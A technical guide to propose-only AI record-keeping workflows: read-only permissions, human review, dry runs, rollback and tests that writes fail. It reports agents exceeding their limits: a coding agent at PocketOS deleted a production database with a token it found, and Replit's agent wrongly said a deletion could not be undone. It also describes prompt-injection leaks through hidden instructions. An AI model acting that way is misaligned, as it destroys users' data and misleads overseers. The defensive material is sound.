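# Read-only proposals, manual fallback and rollback rehearsal in AI-assisted record keeping

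## What a propose-only workflow is and where its risks lie

In a propose-only workflow, an AI system reads an organisation's records and suggests changes but cannot make them. A person decides on each suggestion, and either that person or a separate program carries it out. This suits tasks such as correcting addresses or merging duplicate entries, where a language model can quickly find apparent errors but nobody wants it to make the final decision. The records are kept in the system of record, the database or file store that the organisation treats as authoritative. Letters, invoices and reports draw on it, so an error there spreads to them.

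The running example is an invented organisation with 40,000 contact records. Its numbers are also invented, to keep the arithmetic easy. An AI system proposes 200 corrections each working day, or 1,000 a week, and 4% of them are wrong, which is 8 a day or 40 a week. Two reviewers each have six productive hours a day, or 720 minutes in total. Reviewing a proposal takes one minute, so reviewing a day's proposals takes 200 minutes. Doing the same item by hand takes six minutes.

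### One change from start to finish

Suppose the record for a supplier's bookkeeper gives an address in Leeds, and the supplier's latest letter carries one in York.

The AI step, the part of the workflow in which the model runs, begins by reading the record and the letter. Its credentials only let it read. This technical limit, called the read-only boundary, keeps it from changing the system of record. Permissions enforce the boundary because the model may fail to follow a prompt instruction never to write.

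Next the AI step writes a proposal, which is a structured request to change named records. It has no effect until something else applies it. Here the proposal would name the bookkeeper's record, the address field, the Leeds address now in it, the York address to replace it, and the letter as evidence. GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs AI agents on the same pattern. Its documentation page *Safe Outputs* describes an agent that requests a new issue (a ticket in a project's tracker) and a separate job, with permission to create issues, that creates it. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, each request becomes one line in a file. The privileged job later fetches the file, checks every request against a fixed format and a maximum count, strips dangerous content from the text, and only then acts. The request goes into a file rather than running as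 a live command so that a program or a person can inspect, log or alter it before it takes effect.

The next step is manual review, in which a person approves, amends or rejects the proposal before anything applies it. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review tool for command-line AI agents in which the agent submits its proposal and waits while a person edits and approves it in a browser. The reviewer may also have the results of a dry run, an execution that reports what a change or rollback would do without making it permanent. GitHub's "staged mode", for example, simulates the requested operations and summarises them.

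The GitHub specification does not require a human reviewer and relies mainly on automatic limits and checks. It calls manual approval an inadequate traditional remedy that creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. Whether this objection holds depends on volume. At one minute per proposal, the two reviewers in the example could check 720 a day if they did nothing else. They could therefore handle 200 a day without causing a bottleneck, but at 2,000 the organisation would have to hire more reviewers, check only a sample or do without review.

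An approved proposal goes to the apply step, the separate program or person with write permission. If the proposal is to replace Leeds with York, the apply step makes that change. A plain script is usually better for this than a second AI agent. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends letting agents plan and track the work and using a deterministic script, which follows fixed steps, for critical tasks such as updating a database.

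Finally, Rajeev's script keeps a log. This includes an audit trail of who or what made each change, to which object, when, and what changed, along with an "undo file" that holds the original state or the exact inverse operation. The prior value is the content of a record saved before a change so that someone can restore it, which in the example is the Leeds address. Although the log comes last in this account, the apply step has to save the Leeds address before writing York over it, because afterwards the record no longer contains it.

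Separating the person who proposes a change from the person who approves it is a practice older than AI. Kayhan (2024) of Citigroup explains that under dual approval in banking, a "maker" creates a transaction request and a second person, the "checker", approves it, because everyone eventually makes a mistake. IBM's *Dual authorization* applies the same rule to configuration data, where one administrator's change takes effect only after another approves it.

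### Controls that prevent, detect and correct

Auditors sort controls by when they act. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets the standard those agencies follow in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), commonly called the Green Book. The Green Book defines a preventive control as one designed to avoid an unintended event before it occurs, and a detective control as one designed to discover the event afterwards and correct it in good time. The international security standard ISO/IEC 27002:2022 treats correction as a separate type. According to IsecT (2025), its labels "preventive", "detective" and "corrective" mark controls that work best before, during and after an incident.

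Three types fit record keeping better than two because finding a wrong address and restoring the old one are different jobs, and an organisation could easily be able to do only one of them.

| Control | Type | What it does in the contact example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only boundary | Preventive | Keeps the AI step from changing a contact record directly |
| Dry run | Preventive | Lists the fields that a batch would change, before it changes them |
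| Manual review | Preventive | Stops a wrong address before it reaches the system of record |
| Comparing records with the log | Detective | Turns up a change that no approved proposal explains |
| Rollback | Corrective | Puts the Leeds address back |
| Compensation | Corrective | Offsets a letter already sent to the wrong address |

The manual review row is hard to classify. Review is preventive relative to the event that matters, a wrong value in the system of record, because it happens before that event. One could also fairly call it a detective control, since a reviewer who rejects a bad proposal has detected an error. GAO notes that the same activity can often be preventive or detective depending on when and how people carry it out.

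GAO also tells managers to consider preventive controls first, since they generally use resources most cost-efficiently, and adds that the value of a detective control depends on how quickly the errors it finds are corrected. A wrong address in the contact file probably harms nobody if staff find and fix it the same afternoon, but if it is still there at the next mailing, somebody's invoice goes to a stranger.

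Manual fallback belongs beside these controls, although it corrects nothing. It means that people do the work when the AI step is stopped, unavailable or distrusted. Without it, stopping the AI step also stops the corrections, and staff will hesitate to stop it when they should.

All of these controls need to be tested. A rehearsal is a planned test of a control against pass criteria set in advance, such as restoring fifty test records within an hour with every field correct. Review needs a different kind of test, because a reviewer who approves everything looks much the same as one who reads carefully when there are few errors to catch. The usual method is to place known wrong proposals, called seeded errors, among real ones and measure whether review catches them.

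### Why a workflow that cannot write still needs rollback

Rollback, the return of changed records to their earlier state, is still needed when the AI step can only propose changes, because limiting who can write to the records doesn't ensure that what they write is correct. If the York address came from an old letter that somebody had misfiled, entering it makes the contact file wrong, whether a model, a script or a clerk does so.

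GitHub concedes in its threat analysis that, even with the permission split, format checks and limits in place, an agent may still produce content that seems legitimate but does not suit the context. A well-formed proposal with a plausible but wrong address is one example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more serious one in its worked example of a public grievance system. One agent receives an instruction to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees as part of a summary, and cannot tell that the words came from an attachment and not from the official in charge. A reviewer who sees only the summary cannot tell either.

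Reviewers will approve some wrong proposals. The number has to be measured, but suppose the two reviewers stop 30 of the 40 wrong proposals in a week. Ten wrong values then enter the contact file. If they stop 36, four do. Over a year of fifty working weeks, that makes 500 or 200 wrong values among about 48,000 correct changes. Restoring last month's copy of the whole file would remove the month's correct changes along with its errors, so the log keeps the prior value for each change in addition to a nightly copy of everything.

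A wrong edit can also cause harm outside the record itself. IT Brew reports on a cleaning company whose agent reads job-completion forms and decides whether each one updates an existing record or starts a new one. A wrong decision could overwrite a good record and leave an inaccurate timeline, which could affect payouts. CJ Combs, the consultant who helped set up the agent, later added a holding area for new records, where a second agent looks for duplicates and signs of overwriting and an employee can undo mistakes.

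The apply step can also go wrong even when the proposal is correct. It might write York into the wrong bookkeeper's record, or overwrite a newer address that a colleague entered after the AI step read the old one.

The boundary itself may also fail. An administrator may grant the AI step a broader role to fix an unrelated fault and forget to withdraw it, or a credential with write permission may end up somewhere the AI step can read. The danger is greatest where nobody has deliberately built the separation. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a job on the company's automation service runs in one trust domain by default, so a rogue agent could get at authentication secrets, and GitHub had to add the separation.

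A change that bypasses the read-only boundary is harder to reverse than a reviewer's mistake. It also bypasses the proposal, the review and the log, so the workflow has no saved prior value to restore. Recovery then depends on something outside the workflow, such as the database's own history or a backup that the AI step can't access.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin without permission. The agent had write access from the start, so it was not propose-only, but the case still shows the value of a saved copy. According to IT Brew, earlier checkpoints made it possible to reverse the deletion, although the agent had told Lemkin that this was impossible. Replit's spokesperson attributed that claim to hallucination. Staff should rely on their own documents and rehearsals, rather than on the AI, to know whether they can restore a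 record.

*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for AI agents, similarly treats checks before execution as defences that can fail, and uses reversible execution to deal with the risk that remains when all of them have. The system can restore what lies within its own domain, but it cannot guarantee to reverse effects outside it. The apply step can quickly restore the Leeds address, but it cannot recall a letter that went to York with someone's bank details in it. The organisation then needs compensation, a further action that offsets an effect nobody can exactly undo, such as a refund or a correction notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends marking each class of action in advance as reversible or not. It uses "compensating action" more broadly, for any action that reverses an effect, and recommends that each agent's manifest name one for every tool with a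 reversible effect, so that an automatic safeguard can trigger it without waiting for someone to raise a ticket.

### Rolling back records and rolling back the workflow

"Rollback" can also mean restoring an AI workflow's own configuration, such as its prompt, model or permissions. Confusing this with rolling back the records can easily leave wrong data in place. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists an agent's configuration as model, prompt, memory, tools, orchestration logic and governance constraints, and points out that restoring these does not reverse what the agent has irreversibly done in the outside world. The paper reports no test on a real agent, but this point doesn't need one, because the configuration and the records are stored in different places.

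On 16 April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added a system-prompt instruction meant to make its coding tool, Claude Code, less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt code quality, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. This configuration rollback fixed the tool from then on, but any poor code users had accepted in those four days stayed in their projects until somebody found it.

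The same applies to the contact file. Suppose a faulty prompt goes live on Monday morning and the operators restore the old one on Friday morning, after the AI step has made 800 proposals. Restoring the prompt doesn't change the addresses that the apply step has already written, and somebody still has to withdraw the faulty proposals waiting in the reviewers' queue. If staff restore the addresses but leave the faulty prompt running, the AI step will read the same letters again and may well propose the same wrong corrections. Similarly, withdrawing a write permission that the AI step should never have had prevents further changes through it but doesn't undo the ones already made.

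GAO makes the same distinction for controls in general, where corrective action may address the event or the deficiency in the process that led to it. A faulty prompt calls for both. To connect them, each log entry should include the versions of the prompt and model that produced the proposal. Otherwise, nobody can tell Monday's suspect changes from the previous Friday's sound ones.

Some designers build the separation in. *Exo* (2026) describes an architecture for agents that edit their own code while running, with independent rollback for the agent's code, its stored state and its working environment. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. Their count includes reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an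 effect already committed outside the agent. They judge the last to be the rarest. The figure describes research literature, not the products that organisations buy. A change to a contact record is also easier to undo than most outside effects, because the record is in a database that the organisation controls and restoring a saved prior value is usually enough.

*Exo*'s rollbacks are also worth copying because they preserve the original record of what the agent did, including the failed attempt. When staff restore the Leeds address, the log should add an entry for the change and keep all earlier ones, so that anyone who later asks why a letter went to York can see that the file once listed an address there.

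## How the read-only boundary is enforced and tested

An instruction in the prompt or a read-only database login can keep the AI step from changing the contact file. The instruction works only if the model follows it every time, even when an incoming letter contains hidden text with contrary instructions. With a read-only login, the database checks each command against the permissions an administrator has granted and rejects any update, regardless of why the model issued it.

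If the AI step goes six months without changing a record, it may be unable to, or it may never have tried, and normal use doesn't show which. In April 2026, a small software company called PocketOS discovered that its instructions were not enforced by permissions.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the incident to 24 April. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about thirty hours later.

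A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that authenticates a program, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it also carried authority over everything else in the account. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, which Railway carried out immediately. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume that held the production database, the one customers were using.

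The volume's backups were stored on the volume itself, so they were lost too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The deletion broke written rules the agent had been given. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent cited an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. Crane, who calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing", says this instruction matches both Cursor's documented prompt and his own project's rules. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since the model generated it afterwards and on request,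 but the rule plainly didn't stop the deletion.

Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, did exist, but concedes that the process for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to end up with. Crane seems to be mistaken about environments, but he has a point about operations, because these tokens limit where a program can act and Abdelwahab describes none that limits what it can do there. A token confined to staging would have protected the production database, but one created to manage domains in production might still have deleted it. An AI step that is only supposed to read therefore needs a token that limits operations.

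If a person had made the same deletion through Railway's dashboard, it would have been delayed for 48 hours and could have been undone during that time. The API had no such delay until Railway added one that week. Organisations can easily make the same mistake with a contact file if they put a confirmation box on the staff web form and forget that a program with a database login bypasses the form.

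Reports differ on how much data PocketOS got back. Techzine, a technology news site, wrote that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered. This matches what was known when Crane posted, when the old backup had been restored and Railway could not say whether anything newer had survived. But on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his message and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says the customer is "back up with all their data". He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. So PocketOS recovered its data, and probably all of it. We have only Railway's word that the recovery was complete, but Crane had been attacking Railway in public for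 days and would have had every reason to mention a gap.

PocketOS had not set up a propose-only workflow, and nobody had given the agent that token for its task. The second fact is the relevant one for the contact file, because an organisation can give its AI step a working read-only login and still have no boundary if the apply step's password is in a configuration file on the same machine.

### How GitHub separates the agent from the write permission

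In GitHub Agentic Workflows, an agent requests a new issue and a separate job creates it. The service has rules for the credentials an agent holds and for those it might find.

Before the workflow runs, its author lists the operations that the agent may request, with a maximum for each, and a compiler turns the list into separate jobs with separate permissions. The compiler also computes a hash of the configuration, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if somebody edits the settings later. If the author lists no operations, GitHub's compiler adds the creation of a single issue by default, so a workflow that appears to have no outputs can still cause a write.

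The agent then runs in its own job, with a token that can read the repository (the project's store of files) but not change it. GitHub designed the system for an agent that will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so it runs the agent in a container behind a firewall. It keeps the language model's key in a separate proxy, which forwards the agent's calls without giving it access to the key. The agent can read the host machine's files, because coding work needs compilers and scripts, but it can't change them, and selected directories are blanked out.

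To request a new issue, the agent calls a tool named `create_issue`. A small server in the same job checks that the request has the right fields and appends it as a line to the file of requested operations. It then returns a success message, although no issue exists yet and the server has no access to the interface that could create one.

The agent's job ends by uploading the file to GitHub's artifact storage, and a second job downloads it. The specification forbids sending the requests through environment variables, a network connection or a shared folder, on the grounds that artifact storage provides access control, a log and evidence of tampering. Before contacting GitHub's interface, the second job checks the requests' format, count, text, links, target repository and references to other items, in that order. A malformed request fails by itself, but the job rejects the whole batch if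 the agent has asked for more operations of one type than the author allowed. For the contact file, a cap of 250 proposals a day would allow the usual 200 and stop a hijacked AI step from queuing changes to all 40,000 records.

The second job has only the write permissions its task requires. A job that creates issues can write issues and read the repository's contents, but it can't modify pull requests, which are proposed changes to code.

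GitHub puts the central rule in set notation. At every moment *t* between the agent's start and its end,

permissions(agent, *t*) ∩ {issues:write, pull-requests:write, contents:write, …} = ∅

The symbol ∩ means "what the two sets have in common" and ∅ is the empty set, so the agent must never hold any of the write permissions while it runs. The agent and the second job may share permission to read. Another rule has the same form:

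accessible credentials(agent, *t*) ∩ credentials of the writing job = ∅

The second rule is stricter, because it covers anything the agent can get at by any route, including a leaked file. An agent in the same position as PocketOS's could satisfy the first rule by having been issued only a read token, yet break the second by opening the wrong file. The second rule is also harder to check. A script can test the first by parsing the workflow's permission settings, and GitHub also checks the token's actual scope while the agent runs. For the second, GitHub prescribes a manual security audit.

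GitHub acknowledges that some risk remains after these controls. It suggests monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review for requests that are plausible but wrong and pass every check. Anyone who takes over the repository containing the workflow can rewrite the workflow. In the contact example, the equivalent would be someone who controls the database administrator's account. A badly written list of permitted repositories can let requests reach the wrong one, and the secret scanner can miss secrets in an unfamiliar format.

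The specification recommends a standard conformance test suite for future versions but does not provide one. It also contains a remark about stopping "due to length limits", which looks like leftover text from a language model's draft. The design is sound enough to copy, but organisations that do so will have to write their own tests.

### Why "read-only" is hard to establish

In SQL, the language most databases use, `SELECT` is the command that retrieves data. A filter that lets through only commands beginning with `SELECT` does not enforce a read-only boundary, because a `SELECT` can call a function stored in the database and the function can change a table. For example, `SELECT fix_address(1042, 'York')` looks like a lookup but may well rewrite record 1042. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) say of a classifier they built for AI agents' actions that the opening word is not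 sufficient evidence that a query only reads.

Filters that block forbidden commands can miss any command their developers didn't think to include. The security company Rapid7 lists a flaw of this kind in an Amazon tool that connects AI systems to PostgreSQL databases. The tool's list of disallowed inputs was incomplete, so specially crafted SQL might have modified data despite the read-only restriction.

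AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says the strongest control is a dedicated database role with minimal privileges, because the database then enforces the boundary whatever SQL reaches it. To read data, the role needs permission to connect, use the relevant schemas (groups of tables) and select from their tables. AWS also advises forcing the role's transactions to be read-only.

In PostgreSQL, administrators usually make a role's transactions read-only with a default setting, which a session can switch off. PostgreSQL also lets any role run a newly created function unless an administrator withdraws that permission, and some functions run with their owner's privileges instead of the caller's. A role with no permission to update contacts could therefore switch off the read-only setting and update one by calling `fix_address`. The administrator has to find such functions and withdraw the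 AI step's permission to run them.

Many AI systems reach records through ready-made tools described under a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A tool's developer can label it read-only, destructive, or open to the outside world, but these labels don't restrict the tool. A tool labelled read-only can still write if its login has write permission. According to the protocol's documentation, clients should treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

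Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with a registry they had drafted, which rates 536 tools in five classes from "no effect" to "irreversible". They found comparable labels for 481 of the tools and translated them into the same classes. The label and the rating differed for 118 of these, or 24.5%. The label was more cautious than the rating in 85 cases and less cautious in 33.

In the same data, the labels put 292 tools in the no-effect class. The registry put 280 of these in the same class but listed the other 12 as having some effect. It classed ten of the 12 as irreversible, a category that includes disclosing data to outsiders. If the registry is correct and an organisation admitted every tool labelled read-only, about one in 24 of those tools would have some effect.

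The registry may not be right, though, because its ratings are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry's. Some of the 118 differences between the tool labels and the registry were also inevitable, because the labels can't express one of the five classes. The study therefore doesn't show that a quarter of tool labels are wrong, but it does show how easy it is to miss a write in a tool that sounds harmless. During the review, the AI system proposed the no-effect class for a browser tool called `browser_find` because it missed an option that saves the output to a named file.

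A read-only tool can still do harm by exposing what it reads. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma Security got a GitHub agentic workflow to publish private data by hiding instructions in a public issue. The attack needed only the workflow's access to private repositories and its permission to post a comment. GitHub's rule about write permissions doesn't address this, because it concerns who posts the comment and the harm came from the comment's contents.

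The leak may not need a comment. If the AI step can look up company websites to confirm an address, a malicious letter could contain an instruction to fetch a page whose web address includes a customer's bank details. The AI step would only be reading a page, but its request would send the details to the page's server.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents, all using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests' designers had planted malicious instructions in 949 of the runs. The attack reached its goal in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace it to a particular action in 29. They then checked which of those 29 actions different rules would have paused for approval. A rule that pauses writes but allows reads would have caught 18. A rule that also treats any channel to the outside as dangerous once the agent has read data would have caught all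 29.

All 11 extra cases depend on treating a web request as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web requests as ordinary reads, the total fell from 29 to 18. In the 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, the stricter rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests instead of 1,895. Nobody reran the agents with either rule in place, so the replay doesn't show how many attacks a pause would have prevented. The sample is also small, with 29 cases from one fairly old model. Still, the mechanism is simple enough that an organisation should treat web access as a possible route for data leaks.

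It can also restrict what the AI step sees. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that admits material according to who wrote it and whether a project maintainer has endorsed it. This reduces the chance of hidden instructions getting in. Keeping private data from getting out takes a separate measure. For the contact file, the administrator can block the role from reading the bank details columns, since correcting addresses doesn't require them.

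### Testing that writes fail

In July 2026, AI developers disclosed that test environments they had believed were isolated were not. A permission screen can be just as misleading, so the way to test the read-only boundary is to attempt the forbidden writes and see whether they fail.

A script should make the write attempts using the AI step's own credentials, on the machine or in the container where the AI step runs. The test should not involve the model at this stage, because the error has to come from the database. If a tester asks the model to change an address and it declines because of its prompt, the credentials may still allow the change.

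For the contact file, the script would run against a copy with invented records and the same roles and permissions as the real one.

| Attempt with the AI step's credentials | Expected result | Likely cause if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Update, insert and delete a contact | The database refuses each | The role has a write permission |
| Create, alter and drop a table | The database refuses each | The role owns tables or has administrator rights |
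| Switch the session to read-write, then update a contact | The database refuses the update | The boundary depended on a default setting |
| Call each stored function that writes | The database refuses each | A function runs with its owner's privileges |
| Search the machine for other credentials and try them | The search finds none that can write | Somebody left a password or token within reach, as at PocketOS |
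| Mark its own proposal as approved | The proposal queue refuses | The AI step can bypass review |

The last row is easy to overlook. The AI step needs write access to the queue to submit proposals. If the queue lets it edit a proposal's status as well as its content, it can approve its own work without writing to the contact file. The script should confirm that the AI step can add a proposal but can't approve one.

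Refused writes alone are weak evidence that the permissions work, since a misspelt table name or a dead network connection would also make every write fail. So the script also needs to read a contact with the AI step's credentials and make one of the refused updates with the apply step's credentials, both of which should succeed. If the apply step can change record 1042 and the AI step can't, the permissions are probably the reason.

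The script should also compare the records before and after the attempts, because success and error messages can both mislead. GitHub's server reports success when it has only recorded a request. A stored function might send an email and then fail, so the database returns an error after the harm is done. One way to compare the records is to sort each table and hash its contents before and after the attempts. The hashes should match for every table except the proposal queue, which should now contain the script's test proposal. The script should make this comparison before the apply step's control update, which is supposed to change a record. Nobody else should use the copy during the test, because their edits would look like failures.

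Somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as unchanged. In their tests on the small database SQLite, Waghmare and Sufi compared the table structure and the rows but ignored how the file was laid out on disk. A similar choice makes sense for contacts. If the system records when anybody last viewed a contact, even a permitted read will change that field, so the comparison should leave it out. The comparison should also cover things outside the database that the AI step might reach, such as shared folders and the outgoing mail queue. Waghmare and Sufi also ran three queries on a disposable PostgreSQL database and found its rows intact, but they caution that such narrow checks don't establish the safety of arbitrary SQL. The six rows of the table have the same limitation, because they cover only the routes somebody thought of.

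The copy's permissions may also differ from those on the live database. An administrator could have granted the AI step an extra role on the live database but not on the copy. Exporting both lists of permissions and comparing them takes a few minutes. The script can then try to update a dummy contact created for the test on the live system, so that no real record changes if the update succeeds.

Besides refused writes, GitHub's list of security tests covers planted instructions, attempts to exceed the limits, links to forbidden sites and requests aimed at other repositories. In the contact example, testers could submit 300 proposals against a cap of 250 and check that the apply step rejects the batch. They could also submit a proposal that names a payroll record.

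Testing for leaks requires running the model, because data leaks through channels the AI step is allowed to use. Testers can add an invented contact with a distinctive account number to the copy, then feed in a letter whose hidden text tells the AI step to send that number to a web address they control. The test fails if the number arrives, but a pass shows only that the model resisted that letter, and a differently worded one might still work. Blocking outgoing connections except to a short list of approved sites gives a firmer result, because a script can try an unlisted address directly and check whether the connection fails.

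## From proposal to approved change: previews, dry runs and stale data

When the AI step can only propose changes, the reviewer and the apply step have to work from what the proposal contains. If it contains only a name and a new address, the reviewer can't see which address the new one would replace, and the apply step can't detect whether a colleague has edited the record since the proposal was made.

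### What a proposal has to contain

The proposal for the bookkeeper's record, number 3187 in the queue, might look like this.

| Field | Content of proposal 3187 | What a later step needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | Contact 1042, address field | The apply step finds the right row even if two bookkeepers share a name |
| Current value | The Leeds address | The reviewer compares the old address with the new one |
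| Proposed value | The York address | The apply step writes it |
| Record version | 7 | The apply step refuses to write if anyone has edited the record since the AI step read it |
| Evidence | A link to the supplier's letter | The reviewer checks the York address against its source |
| Expiry | Five working days after submission | The apply step rejects a proposal that has waited too long |

The record version is a counter that goes up by one with each edit. It can't replace the expiry date, because a record can go out of date without anyone editing it. If the bookkeeper moves again and tells nobody, contact 1042 stays at version 7 while the letter gets older.

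GitHub's example request for updating an issue contains only the type of operation, the issue number, the new text, and whether to append that text or replace what is there. It has no field for the current text or its version. Appending is the default, so a request based on an old copy normally deletes nothing, but a replacement could erase anything written since that copy was made. An address correction always replaces something, so it needs both missing fields.

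In July 2026, GitHub (2026) began attaching a reason to each change an agent makes to an issue, along with the agent's confidence in the change (high, medium or low). GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* lists four settings, from holding every change for review to holding only those the agent flags as uncertain. Under the default setting, high-confidence changes take effect at once and people review the rest.

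A reason helps a reviewer but isn't evidence, because the model that misread a letter also writes the reason. The reviewer still needs the letter. The ratings have a similar weakness. Suppose the AI step gives a high rating to three of the eight wrong proposals it makes each day. Under GitHub's default, 15 wrong values a week would enter the contact file unreviewed, compared with ten if the two reviewers check everything and catch three-quarters of the errors. GitHub's announcement gives no error rate for high-confidence changes. Until an organisation has measured its own error rate for these changes, it should use the rating to sort the queue and still review every proposal.

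GitHub also warns that these approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to edit issues can skip the review panel and make the change through the API. The contact file doesn't have this problem as long as the AI step has no write permission.

### Four kinds of dry run

The simplest dry run checks the proposal's format. A program confirms that every required field is present, that the contact number is a number and that the expiry is a date. This check doesn't need access to the contact file, so it can run as soon as the AI step submits a proposal. GitHub requires its server to check limits such as a comment's length while the agent is still working, so the agent has a chance to fix anything over the limit.

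Format checks should reject requests that contain unknown fields. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has a strict setting that does this, but by default it drops the unknown field, returns a warning and processes the rest of the request. If the contact system followed that default, a proposal to change the misspelled field `adress` could pass, change nothing and still count as applied. Even a strict format check cannot confirm that contact 1042 exists.

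A simulation is more realistic because it works out what an operation would do and reports the result without sending the write. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a preview in which the AI does its full analysis, the system skips every write, and a summary lists each issue or comment that would have been created, with all the fields filled in. Authors can stage one risky type of output and let the others run normally. For custom jobs, GitHub only sets a variable indicating that staged mode is on. The author has to write the code that reads it, or the job would send a real message during a preview.

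GitHub suggests running a workflow in staged mode on a real event, adjusting the prompt until the output looks right, and then switching staged mode off. This is a good way to test a prompt, but the next run may differ from the preview because the model generates new output each time. It might propose York in Monday's preview and something else on Tuesday. A reviewer approving an actual change needs to see the stored proposal that the apply step will use.

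Terraform is a tool that sets up cloud servers and storage from a written configuration. To simulate a change, its plan command reads the current state of the existing objects, compares it with the configuration and lists the actions that would make them match, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. It doesn't send those actions to the cloud provider, so it can miss rules that only the provider enforces. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* lists duplicate names and resource limits among the common reasons why applying a plan fails. A simulated contact update could likewise miss a database rule against two contacts sharing an email address.

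Some simulations also skip steps without saying so. Ansible is a tool that configures servers by running a list of tasks, each carried out by a module. Ansible's *Check Mode ("Dry Run")* explains that in check mode, modules that support it report what they would have changed, while the others do and report nothing. An empty report can therefore mean that a task would change nothing or that Ansible never simulated it. Check mode is also less useful when one task depends on the result of another. If the AI step proposes merging two duplicate contacts and then correcting the merged record, a simulation of the correction has no merged record to work on. TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes* also warns that a task marked `check_mode: no` makes real changes to the target even in check mode.

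The next step up in realism is to carry out the write and then cancel it. Databases group commands into transactions, which take effect together when the program commits them or not at all if it rolls them back. In PostgreSQL, a dry run of proposal 3187 looks like this, with the address shortened to its city:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE contacts
SET address = 'York'
WHERE id = 1042
RETURNING *;
ROLLBACK;
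```

The third line from the end picks the record, `RETURNING *` shows the row as it would look after the update, and `ROLLBACK` cancels it. The database actually executes the command, so it applies its permissions, most of its rules, and its triggers (small programs that run automatically when a record changes). A duplicate email address would now produce an error.

Rolling back a dry run doesn't undo everything. PostgreSQL numbers new records from a sequence and doesn't reuse a number when a transaction is cancelled. If a dry run adds a contact numbered 40,001, the next real contact will be 40,002 or later. A gap in contact numbers is harmless, but a gap in invoice numbers may need explaining to an auditor. A rollback also can't unsend an email that a trigger sent through an outside program. The transaction locks the contact's row while it is open, so colleagues couldn't edit that contact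 if the dry run waited for a reviewer's decision before rolling back.

Other problems go undetected because the transaction never commits. An administrator can set PostgreSQL to postpone certain checks until the commit, so a cancelled transaction skips them. Running `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` just before the rollback forces those checks. PostgreSQL also delivers its built-in notifications to other programs only after a commit, so the dry run can't show what those programs would do. The most dangerous mistake is to leave out `BEGIN`. PostgreSQL then normally commits the update at once, and the later `ROLLBACK` produces only a warning that there is no transaction to cancel.

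Kubernetes has a purpose-built dry run, which puts a request through all the normal stages except storage and returns the object it would have stored. Some stages call outside programs that check or alter requests. Kubernetes rejects the dry run if one of these programs might have side effects, and *KEP-576*, the design document for the feature, has developers declare which programs support dry runs. This is safer than a trigger that sends an email even during a preview, but it depends on developers declaring this honestly. The Kubernetes project also cautions against relying on generated values such as identifiers and creation times, which will probably differ in the real write.

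A Kubernetes dry run requires the same permission as the real change. The PostgreSQL dry run likewise requires permission to update contacts, so the AI step can't run it without breaching the read-only boundary. After the AI step submits the proposal, a separate program with write permission should run the dry run and attach the result for the reviewer.

The most realistic dry run applies the changes to a copy of the live data and commits them. Rules and notifications that wait for a commit then take effect, and staff can run that night's invoice export on the result or test a merge followed by a correction that depends on it. The operators can also time a full batch. But somebody first has to disconnect the copy from the mail server and the payment system, or the test may email real customers, and this leaves those connections untested. The copy starts to go out of date as soon as it is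 made, and the test doesn't include the edits colleagues make to the live file during the day. The copy also contains everyone's personal details, so it needs the same protection as the original.

For single-address corrections, a strict format check and a cancelled transaction are probably enough. Preparing a copy is worth the work for merges, large batches and new versions of the apply step. All four methods would accept a correctly formatted York address taken from a misfiled letter, because none of them checks the address against where the bookkeeper works.

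### When a record changes after the preview

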